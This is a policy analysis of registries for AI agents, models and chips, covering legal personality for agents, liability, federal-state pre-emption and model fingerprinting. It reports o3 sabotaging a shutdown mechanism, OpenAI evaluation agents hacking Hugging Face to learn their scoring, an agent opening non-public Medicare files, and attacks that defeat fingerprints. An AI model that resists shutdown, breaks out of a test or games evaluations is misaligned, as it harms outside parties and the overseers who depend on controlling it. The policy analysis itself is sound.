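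The draft *AI AGENT Act* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) would have the Federal Trade Commission keep a register of "trusted, secure" agents. Registered agents would have to put their users' interests first and show websites that they had valid authorisation. In exchange, they would get guaranteed access to certain large platforms, which according to CyberScoop are those with more than 50 million monthly customers or subscribers. The main purpose is to help small companies compete. Because the Commission would approve agents against set standards, registration would be a licence, but a voluntary one, so agents could stay anonymous by not applying.

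### The agent as a legal person

The operator's name and address may not be enough for the supplier, because the operator might be bankrupt or abroad, or might have given its agent sensible instructions that the agent ignored. *How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), distinguishes two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects an agent's action to a human, as the first kind of register tries to do. "Thick" identity picks out the agent itself, so that a court can punish it.

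Arbel and colleagues compare an AI agent to an employee. If a Walmart worker killed people and the law could punish only Walmart, the worker, who was best placed to prevent the crime, would have no legal reason to do so. Walmart can't watch every employee all day, just as an operator can't watch every decision its agents make, and an operator that tried would get little benefit from using agents.

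A court can influence an AI agent, the argument goes, if the agent pursues goals and changes its behaviour when a penalty would interfere with them. This does not imply that the agent is conscious. The court must penalise the right agent, however, which is difficult with copies. In one thought experiment, Anna and Betty are identical twins. If Betty commits the crimes and Anna always takes the blame, Betty has no reason to stop. Punishing only one twin is also useless if both are content as long as either of them prospers.

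It is hard to tell whether a model cares what happens to its copies. In a 2025 Palisade Research experiment, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models care about their copies as they do about themselves, but the models may just have been sensitive to the wording.

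One proposal avoids having to count agents by creating the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. The owner gives an AI manager a secret digital key, and the law treats an act as the company's only if it is signed with that key. The manager can lend other agents limited powers, such as booking one taxi before Friday. If the company breaks a contract or injures someone, it pays from its own assets, which include the computing power its agents run on.

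This is supposed to make the agents police one another. A manager that needs the company's money and chips to achieve its goals has reason to be careful about which agents it trusts with the key. Arbel and colleagues expect companies whose managers choose badly to go bankrupt, and each surviving A-corp to behave, over time, like a single agent with consistent goals, however many copies it contains.

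The theory is ingenious, but it depends on agents having lasting goals. An agent that Operator starts in the morning to buy desks and shuts down at night may have no reason to care whether the company can afford chips next month. The signature is also more useful for proving a contract than a break-in, because an agent that intended harm would avoid signing anything. Investigators would have to find it some other way, perhaps through the company's purchases of computing power.

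### Who pays when the agent cannot

Hadfield's condition that such an agent have assets or insurance would matter a great deal to the supplier. Suppose Operator puts $5,000 into an A-corp, and its agent orders $40,000 of furniture. If the A-corp can't pay the bill and has no insurance, the supplier loses at least $35,000. Under the first kind of register, Operator would be liable for its agent and would owe her the full $40,000.

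Proposals differ on how much to protect an AI's creators and owners from liability. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes one in which the AI would have to carry insurance and its creators would be liable only for egregious conduct. Arbel and colleagues, who are stricter, would let courts pursue an A-corp's owners personally if it had too little capital or served as a cover for fraud. Anyone who ordered the wrongdoing or negligently built a harmful system would also remain liable. With those exceptions, an A-corp would protect its owners about as well as an ordinary company does, or somewhat less.

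In a resolution of February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused. As *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains, this seems to have meant a limited kind of legal personality, under which a robot might have assets and insurance but no constitutional rights.

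More than 150 specialists in robotics, AI, law and ethics objected in an open letter to the Commission in April 2018. They thought Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and so had been too quick to assume that nobody could prove who was liable for damage robots caused. They also rejected three possible models for a robot's legal status. A status based on a human being's might give the robot rights to dignity, pay or citizenship. One based on a company's would require humans behind the robot to represent and direct it. A trust would be complicated and would still leave a human trustee ultimately responsible.

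The first of these three objections is the easiest to answer, because a legislature can let an agent own a bank account without letting it vote, just as it does for companies. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) similarly answers the claim that legal status requires consciousness by pointing out that companies, trusts and states have legal status but are not conscious.

The objection about companies is harder to answer. An A-corp partly answers it by having human owners, but by design those owners do not direct the company. Lynn LoPucki, an American law professor, argued in 2018 that companies run by algorithms would be useful mainly for crime and that the law should ban them. He also feared that they would move to whichever country had the weakest rules, as some shipowners do. Arbel and colleagues reply that a government could make registration a condition of selling to Americans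 or using American computing power. This might work on agents that need customers, but a criminal's agent could avoid both.

The letter's claim that Parliament exaggerated the abilities of robots is no longer convincing, because agents can now do far more than the robots of 2018. But that doesn't mean nobody can find the humans responsible. European institutions moved away from electronic personality anyway. In 2019 the Commission's expert group on AI advised against it, and in 2020 Parliament itself said that AI systems had no legal personality.

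Roman law also offers a precedent for giving an agent money without making it a person. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) discusses the *peculium*, a fund that a slave could trade with despite having no legal personality. The master was generally liable for the slave's debts only up to the value of the fund. A modern law could let an operator set aside money for its AI agent in the same way, but a supplier would still want to know how much was in the fund before delivering goods.

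### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI itself revealed this to the public, as the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports.

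A perfect register could therefore have saved nine days at most, counting from the start of the attack. A real one would probably have saved none, because OpenAI intended these agents to stay inside a test and would have had no reason to register them for business with strangers. No one could have relied on agents that were exceeding their limits to identify themselves, either. An identifier would have helped only if OpenAI's network had automatically attached it to everything the agents sent, including traffic OpenAI did not expect to leave the test.

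Even then, the identifier would have led Hugging Face only to OpenAI. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning in August 2026. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation would score them. These details have to come from records of what the agents did and wrote, which only the developer is likely to have.

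Giving the agents legal personality would have added very little, and Hugging Face would surely have preferred to sue OpenAI. The agents had no money and did not own the chips they ran on. A court would also have had to decide whether they were one defendant or 700.

### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported this to the Australian government in September. A register could have saved more time in this case, about three months.

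If the portal had required and logged identifiers from automated visitors, an official who noticed the access in June could have looked up the agent and called OpenAI the same day. But a logged identifier helps only once a person or program has a reason to look for it, and a valid one might even make a visit seem less suspicious.

The government got the agent's identity from the developer, so a rule about the developer's records would probably have helped more than a register. Which rule would have helped depends on when OpenAI knew about the incident. If it knew in June, a deadline for reporting incidents would have shortened the wait. If it found out only in September, the rule would have had to require it to review its agents' activity sooner.

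The furniture order is a much better case for a register, because Operator needs the supplier to accept the order, which gives it a reason to show a valid identifier. For agents that go where nobody sent them, the most relevant part of the current proposals is the Stop Rogue AI Act's standard for tamper-proof logs. The bill would bind developers to that standard only through their dealings with the federal government.

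## The case against registering models or compute

Some people would punish those who do harm with AI instead of registering models or chips. Perault (2025) makes this case in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. Critics also worry that a register might turn into a licence, attract thieves, give politicians leverage over companies, or duplicate what another state already requires.

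### Punishing misuse

Perault points out that no single law governs how companies build computers, but a person who uses one to commit a crime is still guilty. American law treated the internet the same way. Websites and their users had to obey the law, but Congress did not regulate TCP/IP, the technical rules computers use to exchange data. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, prosecutors charge the attacker, but "lawmakers don't create a separate legal regime to dictate how hammers are made".

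On this view, most of the necessary laws already exist. Fraud, deceptive trade practices and civil rights violations are illegal whether or not they involve a chatbot. An essay in Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which governs what AI tools may do with patients' data even though it predates most of them. Perault thinks prosecutors may need technical training and agencies may need to share more information, but neither requires a new law about building models.

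Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, compare a Ford F-150, a large pickup truck, with a small Fiat. The truck is more powerful, but teenagers driving Fiats at 90 miles an hour are more dangerous than careful drivers driving trucks through a city at 10. Similarly, a small model that advises patients might do more harm than a huge one in a research lab. Frazier and Reddie would look at whether a model's training data suits its job. A model that learned medicine from North American hospitals may be unreliable in a rural African clinic, however much compute was used to train it.

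This is a good argument against using compute to measure danger, but a weaker one against registration. American states register both the truck and the Fiat, and number plates help the police catch the teenagers. Frazier and Reddie also want developers to disclose where their training data came from, how old it is and how it performs on measures of bias. They suggest the industry could run this as a voluntary scheme, like age ratings for video games. Developers in the scheme would still disclose more about their training data than McKernon and colleagues' registry would initially require.

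An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that nobody can certify a model as safe before release, because testers would have to foresee every tool it might use, including tools that don't exist yet. It argues instead for continuous checks on how AI behaves in the real world. This objection applies mainly to licences, since registering a model doesn't certify that it is safe.

### Faults that users cannot detect

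Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that some dangers arise in training and that a model's users have little ability to detect them. Suppose a bank buys a model that learned during training to deceive its users. The bank's staff may be the first people it deceives, and fining the bank would not help them find or repair the fault.

Perault could answer that the bank can sue the developer, or demand a warranty before it buys. This might work for ordinary losses that the bank notices, but would work much less well for a disaster that costs more than the developer is worth. A register might not reveal the fault either, however, if the developer's own tests had missed it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's reply is therefore a strong reason to put duties on developers, but it does not show that registration should be one of them.

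Their other reply is that rules about use can burden far more companies than rules about development. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025, would have applied to developers, distributors and business users of AI. They would have had to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment for any system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to a job or to services such as banking, insurance and education.

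The bill defined a "decision" so broadly that it might have included small steps towards a final decision. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a small business that advertises a job on social media. An algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, so the business might need to assess the algorithm before posting. By their own account the bill exempted small businesses as users, but a larger employer would face the same problem and would have to answer questions about the algorithm that even AI researchers might find difficult.

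Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* also argues that rules about "use" or "risk" may sound friendlier to business but often cover much more. However, HB 1709 is an example of a new law about use, and Perault mostly wants to enforce existing ones. A legislature can also write a lighter law, as Colorado did in May 2026 when it replaced its 2024 AI Act with one based on giving people notice, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against the original.

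The two kinds of rule also address different harms, which is a reason to have both. Maldonado observes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that laws on the most advanced models are about mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, while laws on discrimination and surveillance concern how people use a system. A register of large models would do little for someone unfairly rejected by a small hiring program, and officials won't learn from a discrimination lawsuit whether a new model can help design a pathogen.

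### From a list to a licence

Some critics would accept a short registration form if they believed it would stay short. They fear that once officials have a list, they will be tempted to add conditions for being on it after the next disaster. Advocates can't completely dismiss this fear, because McKernon and colleagues, who propose a registry, expect that a government might later use it to introduce licences.

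The American register for dangerous pathogens became something close to a licence within a few years. From 1997, laboratories had to register if they sent or received certain germs and toxins. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended the duty to laboratories that merely possessed them, and required the government to vet the people with access. Many people would consider this an improvement, but it supports the critics' prediction that registration turns into licensing.

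Securities are an example of the opposite. Since 1933, American companies have had to register most public offerings of shares by filing information about their business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can object if the information is incomplete or misleading, but even after several disasters on Wall Street, it still does not decide whether the shares are a good investment.

Congress is already considering stronger powers over AI. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to publish information about them, report incidents and undergo outside review. The government would license the outside reviewers but not the models. The bill would also allow an emergency order restricting a model that threatens an imminent catastrophe, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to a summary by the office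 of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

On the day the bill was introduced, Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports it, asked for powers to act before a catastrophe is imminent. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wants the government to have authority to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models. These demands show that the same people often call for both disclosure and control. But the demands don't depend on a registry, since the bill's sponsors wrote an emergency power without creating a registry.

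A legislature could reduce the risk by requiring officials to accept every complete filing and giving them no power to suspend one. A later legislature could repeal this protection, but it would have to do so openly. However, the protection would also prevent officials from suspending a dangerous model.

### Large firms and small ones

Perault warns that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated law, while a start-up can't. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), makes a similar argument about liability. He thinks that if the law holds the creators of general-purpose models responsible for every misuse, only "big businesses with well funded legal teams" will be able to create them. Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in the success of start-ups, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

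The objection that registration hurts small firms has little force against New York's short registration form, which only large companies must file. The rest of the RAISE Act will cost those companies much more. The model registry proposed by McKernon and colleagues would be harder on small firms because it has no revenue test, and its lower threshold for high-risk fields could cover a biology start-up with 20 employees. Requiring buyers to check registration might also lead cautious ones to choose a famous developer, whose registration they can take for granted.

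A register can also grow without any change in the law. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will have used more than 10^26 operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. She calls the unnecessary duties on their developers a "compliance tax". The burden of registration alone is unknown. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to have most of the information already, but they designed the registry, and New York's portal opened too recently to test their prediction.

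### A file worth stealing

If a government collected details of every advanced model, spies and rival companies would want to read them. Discussing their own proposal, Frazier and Reddie warn that "aggregation of sensitive model data increases the risk of misuse or competitive harm", but they don't think this is a reason to abandon disclosure.

Governments sometimes lose control of such files. In 2016 hackers got into EDGAR, the system American companies use to file reports with the SEC, and read earnings announcements before publication. The SEC later accused a group of traders of using the announcements to make more than $4 million. In January 2024 an intruder broke into an online tool that chemical plants used to send their security plans to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agency found no evidence that the intruder had taken anything, but warned the companies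 that someone might have seen their files.

Advocates reply that a registry can hold very little and keep it confidential. Leaving out the weights and training data, as Hadfield and colleagues propose, removes the most valuable things to steal. But the entry McKernon and colleagues propose would still include test results and a description of the developer's security. A thief could use the test results to find out which models are best at dangerous work, and the security description to plan how to steal one. Officials could reduce the danger by reading these documents at the developer's office and recording only that they had done so, but this would make it harder for them to compare models.

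The other registries would reveal different things to a thief. New York's registry holds ownership details and contacts, which are much less sensitive. A register of clusters would mostly show where large data centres are, which is hard to hide anyway. A register of training runs would tempt thieves more, because it would describe models that rivals don't yet know exist.

### Political pressure

Officials might also use a registry to punish a company they dislike. They could threaten to suspend its model, leak an embarrassing test result or demand repeated corrections to its registration form. A company that needs to stay registered might give in without going to court.

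The American government has already put this sort of pressure on an AI developer without a registry. The Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute that involved autonomous weapons and the use of AI to process intelligence. A federal court in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. The case suggests that a government determined to punish a developer can do so without a registry, but also that officials may misuse a registry if they have one.

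A suspension could be more damaging than the Pentagon's designation if buyers had a duty to check the registry. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, the developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify its order, and then appeal to the courts. Congress would receive a copy of each order. A registry with suspension powers should have at least these protections, though one that only collects names needs them less.

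### Fifty registers or one

If every state copied New York's form, ten developers would file 500 statements every two years, nearly all containing the same names and addresses. This would be annoying but not very hard, since companies that operate nationwide already register to do business in many states. Fifty registries of models would be much worse, because each could have its own rule about when an updated model needs a new entry.

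President Trump cited duplication as one of his main reasons for opposing state AI laws. In his December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he objected to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund.

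The order asks the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, so it is not an argument against registration as such. It also says the administration's proposed legislation should not override lawful state rules on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", with an exception for general permitting reforms. Federal law might therefore end a state register of models but leave a state register of data centres in place.

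A president can't repeal state laws by executive order. Federal law can override state law, which is called **pre-emption**, but this normally requires a statute or a valid federal regulation. Congress had passed no such statute by the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

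Political pressure has been more effective. In February 2026 the White House told a Utah senator that a bill on frontier developers was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate.

Proposals in Congress have become narrower. In June, Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development, but not on AI use, for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. New York's list of company names and owners does not clearly fall into any of these areas, though other parts of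 the RAISE Act do.

In November, Trahan proposed a further change, "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to it. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Trump can veto their bills, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. A federal floor would also do little to reduce duplication, because states could keep adding requirements above it.

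The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding the patchwork of state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group, using its own assumptions, expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, so it gives almost no information about the cost of registering developers or models.

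At a debate in December, the group's president, Matt Schruers, argued that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses, some of which might withdraw from a state. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also reports that Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, replied by objecting to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". For registration, both men could get much of what they want if one federal office collected the information and shared it with the states.

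### Which registries the objections fit

Every registry costs something to run, and any legislature can later add conditions to it. The other objections depend on what the registry contains and what officials can do with it.

| Objection | Strongest against | Weakest against |
|---|---|---|
| The law should deal with use | Registries of models, chips and training runs | Registries of agents, or of high-risk uses, as in the EU |
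| A list becomes a licence | Any registry with a power to refuse or suspend entries | A registry that must accept every complete filing |
| Small firms suffer | Registries of models with low thresholds | Registries of developers with high revenue |
| Thieves will want the file | Registries of models and training runs | Registries of developers |
| Officials will misuse it | A power to suspend, combined with a buyer's duty to check | A published list of names |
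| States will duplicate work | State registries of models | A single federal registry |

The argument for regulating only the use of AI comes closest to ruling out registries of models and compute altogether. But a law against misuse can be enforced only if there is someone to prosecute or sue, and the furniture supplier still doesn't know who was running the agent that placed an order with her. If agents become common, people who make this argument may have a good reason to want a register of AI users.

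## Who is bound after a model is modified, copied, sold or stolen

People who agree on what to register can still disagree about who should answer for a model once someone else has it. An aircraft has one serial number and can be in only one place, and a ship keeps its IMO number when it is sold. A model can be in thousands of places at once, and anyone with a copy can change it daily.

In the example of Lab, Host, Buyer and Operator, Lab trained its model with 2×10^26 FLOP and sold Buyer a copy of the weights. The table shows who would have duties after each of five events. Rival is a new company that trains a small model on answers from Lab's large one.

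| Event | Registry of developers | Registry of models | Registry of chips | Registry of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer fine-tunes its copy | Lab; also Buyer, if it trains enough to count as a developer | Lab; also Buyer, if its version counts as a new model | Owner of the chips Buyer uses | Operator, whose agents need a new system identifier |
| Lab publishes the weights | Lab | Lab | Owners of the chips that run the copies | Whoever runs agents on a copy |
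| Another company buys Lab | Lab, under its new parent | Lab | Lab, for any chips it owns | No change |
| Rival trains a small model on Lab's answers | Rival, if it is large enough | Rival, if the small model qualifies | Owner of the chips Rival uses | Whoever runs agents on the small model |
| A thief copies the weights | Lab | Lab | Owner of the chips the thief uses | The thief, who is unlikely to register |

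These events disrupt registries of chips and agents least, because a chip's owner must register it whatever it computes, and Operator must register its agents whichever model they use. But an official couldn't learn from either registry that Buyer's model might share a fault with Lab's. A registry of models could show this, as long as it tracked Buyer's version.

### Buyer fine-tunes its copy

Suppose Buyer spends 5×10^25 FLOP on teaching its copy to plan chemistry experiments. This is a quarter of what Lab spent on the original.

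The EU's AI Act places most duties on a model's provider, usually the company that developed it and put it on the market. The Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes make a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

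A third of 2×10^26 FLOP is about 6.7×10^25, so Buyer would become a provider if it used 7×10^25 FLOP but not if it used 5×10^25. As a provider, it would have to notify the Commission and assess the risks of its version, because Lab's original is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Lab would keep its own duties, and lawyers at Slaughter and May advise that both companies may need to comply.

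Buyer can do this calculation only if it knows or can estimate how much compute Lab used. Otherwise, the threshold falls to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24, and Buyer would be a provider in both cases. Lab can therefore create duties for Buyer by keeping the figure secret, so Buyer has good reason to ask for it before signing the contract.

Even a disclosed figure can be disputed, because the Commission accepts estimates of training compute with an error of up to 30 percent. If Lab reports 2×10^26, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.4×10^26 to 2.6×10^26. A third of the true figure would then be between 4.7×10^25 and 8.7×10^25, a range that includes both of Buyer's modifications.

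The rule does not apply to Lab. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that anything the original provider does after the first large training run counts as part of the same model. Lab could use 7×10^25 FLOP on an update without creating a new model, although it would have to keep its documents and risk assessments up to date. If Buyer fine-tunes the model through Lab's API, it may be unclear which company counts as the modifier. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, which would favor treating Lab as the modifier.

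A chain of companies could also avoid the threshold. If three companies modify the model in turn and each uses 5×10^25 FLOP, together they add 75 percent to Lab's compute, but none adds more than a third to the compute of the model it received. The guidelines have no rule for counting their modifications together.

The Commission thinks few modifications currently meet the one-third test. Its *General FAQ* adds that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

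New York's register would probably not include Buyer in either case. The final text of the RAISE Act defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". Buyer's modified model is a frontier model because its total compute includes Lab's original run, but Buyer itself has used no more than 7×10^25 operations.

A lawyer for the state could argue that Lab's training compute counts as Buyer's because Buyer acquired the weights. The Act does count the original run together with any changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". But on this reading, a company that briefly fine-tuned a frontier model could become a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to ask whether their own training exceeds 10^26 operations, and does not treat firms that only build applications on other people's models as frontier developers.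 Operator is even less likely to be covered. National Law Review notes that buying an ordinary AI application does not make a business a developer.

The section published by the New York State Senate sets a penalty for "any person" who operates a model without a current filing. That penalty probably doesn't apply to Buyer either, because only large frontier developers have to file. Davis Polk, another law firm, describes it as a penalty for those developers and doesn't discuss the words "any person". No court has ruled on the question, because the Act doesn't take effect until January.

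California's vetoed SB 1047 took a third approach. One version covered any model made by using at least 3×10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

| Rule | Threshold for Buyer | Buyer spends 5×10^25 | Buyer spends 7×10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, if Buyer knows Lab's compute | 6.7×10^25 | Not a provider | Provider |
| EU guidelines, if Buyer can't know or estimate it | 3.3×10^24 | Provider | Provider |
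| SB 1047, in the version before the Assembly | 3×10^25 | Covered | Covered |
| RAISE Act, on the likeliest reading | 10^26, counting only Buyer's training | Not covered | Not covered |

A fixed threshold is easier to apply because Buyer doesn't need to know anything about Lab's training. The Commission prefers a relative one because training on the same data takes more compute when the model is larger. Under a fixed threshold, a minor change to a very large model might count while a complete overhaul of a smaller one does not.

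Neither kind of threshold would cover the fine-tuned model that recommended hitmen. The Commission's full test might cover it, because a small modification can still significantly change a model's risks. However, the FAQ describes the one-third threshold as if it were the whole test, so a company that read only the FAQ could conclude that it had no obligations.

### Lab publishes the weights

If Lab uploads its weights to a public repository, the European Commission regards Lab, not the repository's host, as the provider. Open-source release exempts smaller models from some paperwork, but not models with systemic risk. Lab could avoid becoming a provider if it supplied the model only outside the EU and clearly ruled out its use in the EU. A company that built the model into a European product anyway would be the provider.

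New York's law also leaves the duties with Lab, because letting others use or copy a model counts as deploying it. Lab must publish a transparency report, but people who download the weights don't have to register.

Developers object to being responsible for copies they can't see. *More on SB 53*, an article on California's law, argues that the original developer could be fined when strangers modify its model. It proposes a sentence saying that changes by unaffiliated third parties create no new duties for the original developer. This seems fair, since a developer can't report on a version it has never seen. New York's law arguably works this way already, because it requires a report from a frontier developer that deploys a modified version.

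But such a rule can leave no one responsible for reporting on a dangerous version. If Buyer used 7×10^25 operations to modify the model and released the result in New York, Lab would not have deployed that version and Buyer would not be a frontier developer, so neither would have to publish a transparency report about it.

Recalling a published model is also difficult. The Commission can ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but Lab can delete the file only from places it controls. Suspending the model's registration would do more if businesses had to check the registration of models they download for their own use, but Hadfield leaves open whether they would have to. Even then, suspension would not stop someone willing to break the law at home.

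### Another company buys Lab

If a larger company buys all of Lab's shares, Lab still exists and is still the developer. In New York, Lab would have to report the change of ownership. If the new parent merges Lab into itself, it will normally inherit Lab's legal duties along with its debts.

A sale of the model without the company is harder to deal with. Under the first version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), if a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, the recipient became the "large developer" and took over the duties. The final version omits this rule, so a company can now buy Lab's model outright without having to register.

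The old rule had gaps too. It would not have applied to the copy Lab sold to Buyer, because Lab kept its own rights. Lab could also have escaped its duties by selling everything to a shell company with no staff, since the rule did not require the recipient to be able to perform them.

European law is also unclear about who the provider is when a company buys a lab's finished model and rebrands it. The AI Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The buyer neither developed the model nor had it developed, and the European Commission's examples of providers don't include this case.

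A legislature could require a model's new owner to register it in their own name, as an aircraft's new owner must. It would need to decide which sales count, because a lab might sell 500 copies of a model's weights and still own the model. For example, it could require registration from anyone who acquires the right to release the model to others.

### Rival trains on the model's answers

Rival can distil Lab's model without seeing its weights by paying for API access, asking millions of questions and training a small model on the answers.

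Suppose Rival uses 5×10^23 FLOP for training, and Lab's servers use another 4×10^22 to produce the answers. Under the European Commission's guidelines, Rival must count the computation used to produce the answers, including those it discards, unless the answers are publicly accessible. It does not have to count the 2×10^26 FLOP used to train Lab's model. Its total is therefore 5.4×10^23 FLOP, about 5 percent of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Rival would probably have the ordinary duties for a general-purpose model, which the Commission generally expects to apply above 10^23 FLOP.

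It makes sense not to count Lab's training, because almost any new model learns something from the AI-written text on the internet. If every developer had to add the compute of the older models that wrote it, even a tiny model might exceed the threshold. But under the Commission's method, a small model could have some of a large one's dangerous abilities without triggering any of the extra duties. The Commission could still designate Rival's model as a systemic risk if it found out what the model could do.

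New York's original bill tried to cover distilled models if the compute for making them cost more than $5 million. California's law had no such clause, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). New York's clause would not have covered Rival, whose training takes about 350,000 chip-hours at the speed assumed for Lab's chips. Even at $5 an hour, that would cost less than $2 million. The bill's $100 million spending test would also have excluded a company as small as Rival. The clause would mainly have prevented large developers from keeping their own small distilled models outside the law.

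The AI Alliance, which campaigned against the bill, objected that an open-source developer would have to assess and mitigate every risk of any smaller model distilled from its own. It called this "clearly an impossibility". The bill required somewhat less: a developer had to describe how it would test whether its model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. A developer could run some tests of this kind before release, but it could not examine every model that others might later make.

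Binding Rival makes more sense, because Rival knows what it has built. McKernon and colleagues' registry would set a lower threshold for high-risk fields, so it would include Rival's model if the model had learned mainly from data about cyberattacks, for example. It would probably leave out a general chatbot.

### A thief copies the weights

A thief is unlikely to register anything, so officials depend on Lab to report the theft. New York requires Lab to report a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury. The state's original bill also covered a theft that was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt yet.

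The EU requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office counts serious security breaches as such incidents when someone takes the weights or the model copies itself outside the provider's systems. Lab would therefore have to report the theft to the AI Office without undue delay, whether or not anyone had been injured.

A registry of chips would probably not find the stolen copy. If Lab's model has a trillion weights of one byte each, the file is about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 could hold the model, compared with the 57,900 that Lab needed to train it. The thief could run it on two ordinary servers with eight chips each. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would not require declaring a cluster that size, since its limit is 16 H100s.

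A registry of models could make a stolen copy harder to sell. If businesses had to check a model's registration, most would refuse one that the seller could not connect to a valid entry. A cloud provider could also compare its customers' files with the hash of the stolen weights, if it was allowed to look at them. But a criminal who uses the copy privately has no buyers to check its registration, and can easily change the hash.

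### Recognising a modified copy

A hash identifies only exact copies. To check whether Buyer's version came from Lab's, an inspector therefore needs a **fingerprint**, a feature of the model that survives modification.

One kind of fingerprint comes from the random values a developer gives a model's weights before training, which leave traces afterwards. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues used these traces to test whether two models had the same starting point. They measured how similar the models were, then shuffled interchangeable parts of one model to see how much similarity would occur by chance. Among the 210 possible pairs of 21 open models, the test correctly identified every pair with a common origin, and it still worked after extensive fine-tuning.

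Someone can defeat this test by rearranging the weights. Zhu and colleagues designed another that still worked on rearranged weights in their experiments, though they could not calculate its exact error rate. Both tests require the weights of both models, which most proposed registries would not hold, so an inspector would have to get them from the companies. Neither test would connect Rival's model to Lab's, because Rival started from its own random values.

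Another kind of fingerprint can be checked through an API. A lab can train its model to give unusual answers to secret questions, then put those questions to a service it suspects of running the model. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues put 24,576 of these fingerprints into a model with 8 billion weights without making it noticeably less useful, and the fingerprints persisted after fine-tuning (*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, 2025). A lab needs many fingerprints because a thief who sees a question can block it.

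These fingerprints are much less reliable against a determined thief. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery, Contente and colleagues attacked ten recent methods and got around all of them while keeping the model useful. Fingerprints may catch a company that is careless about its records, but officials should not assume that a model without one is original.

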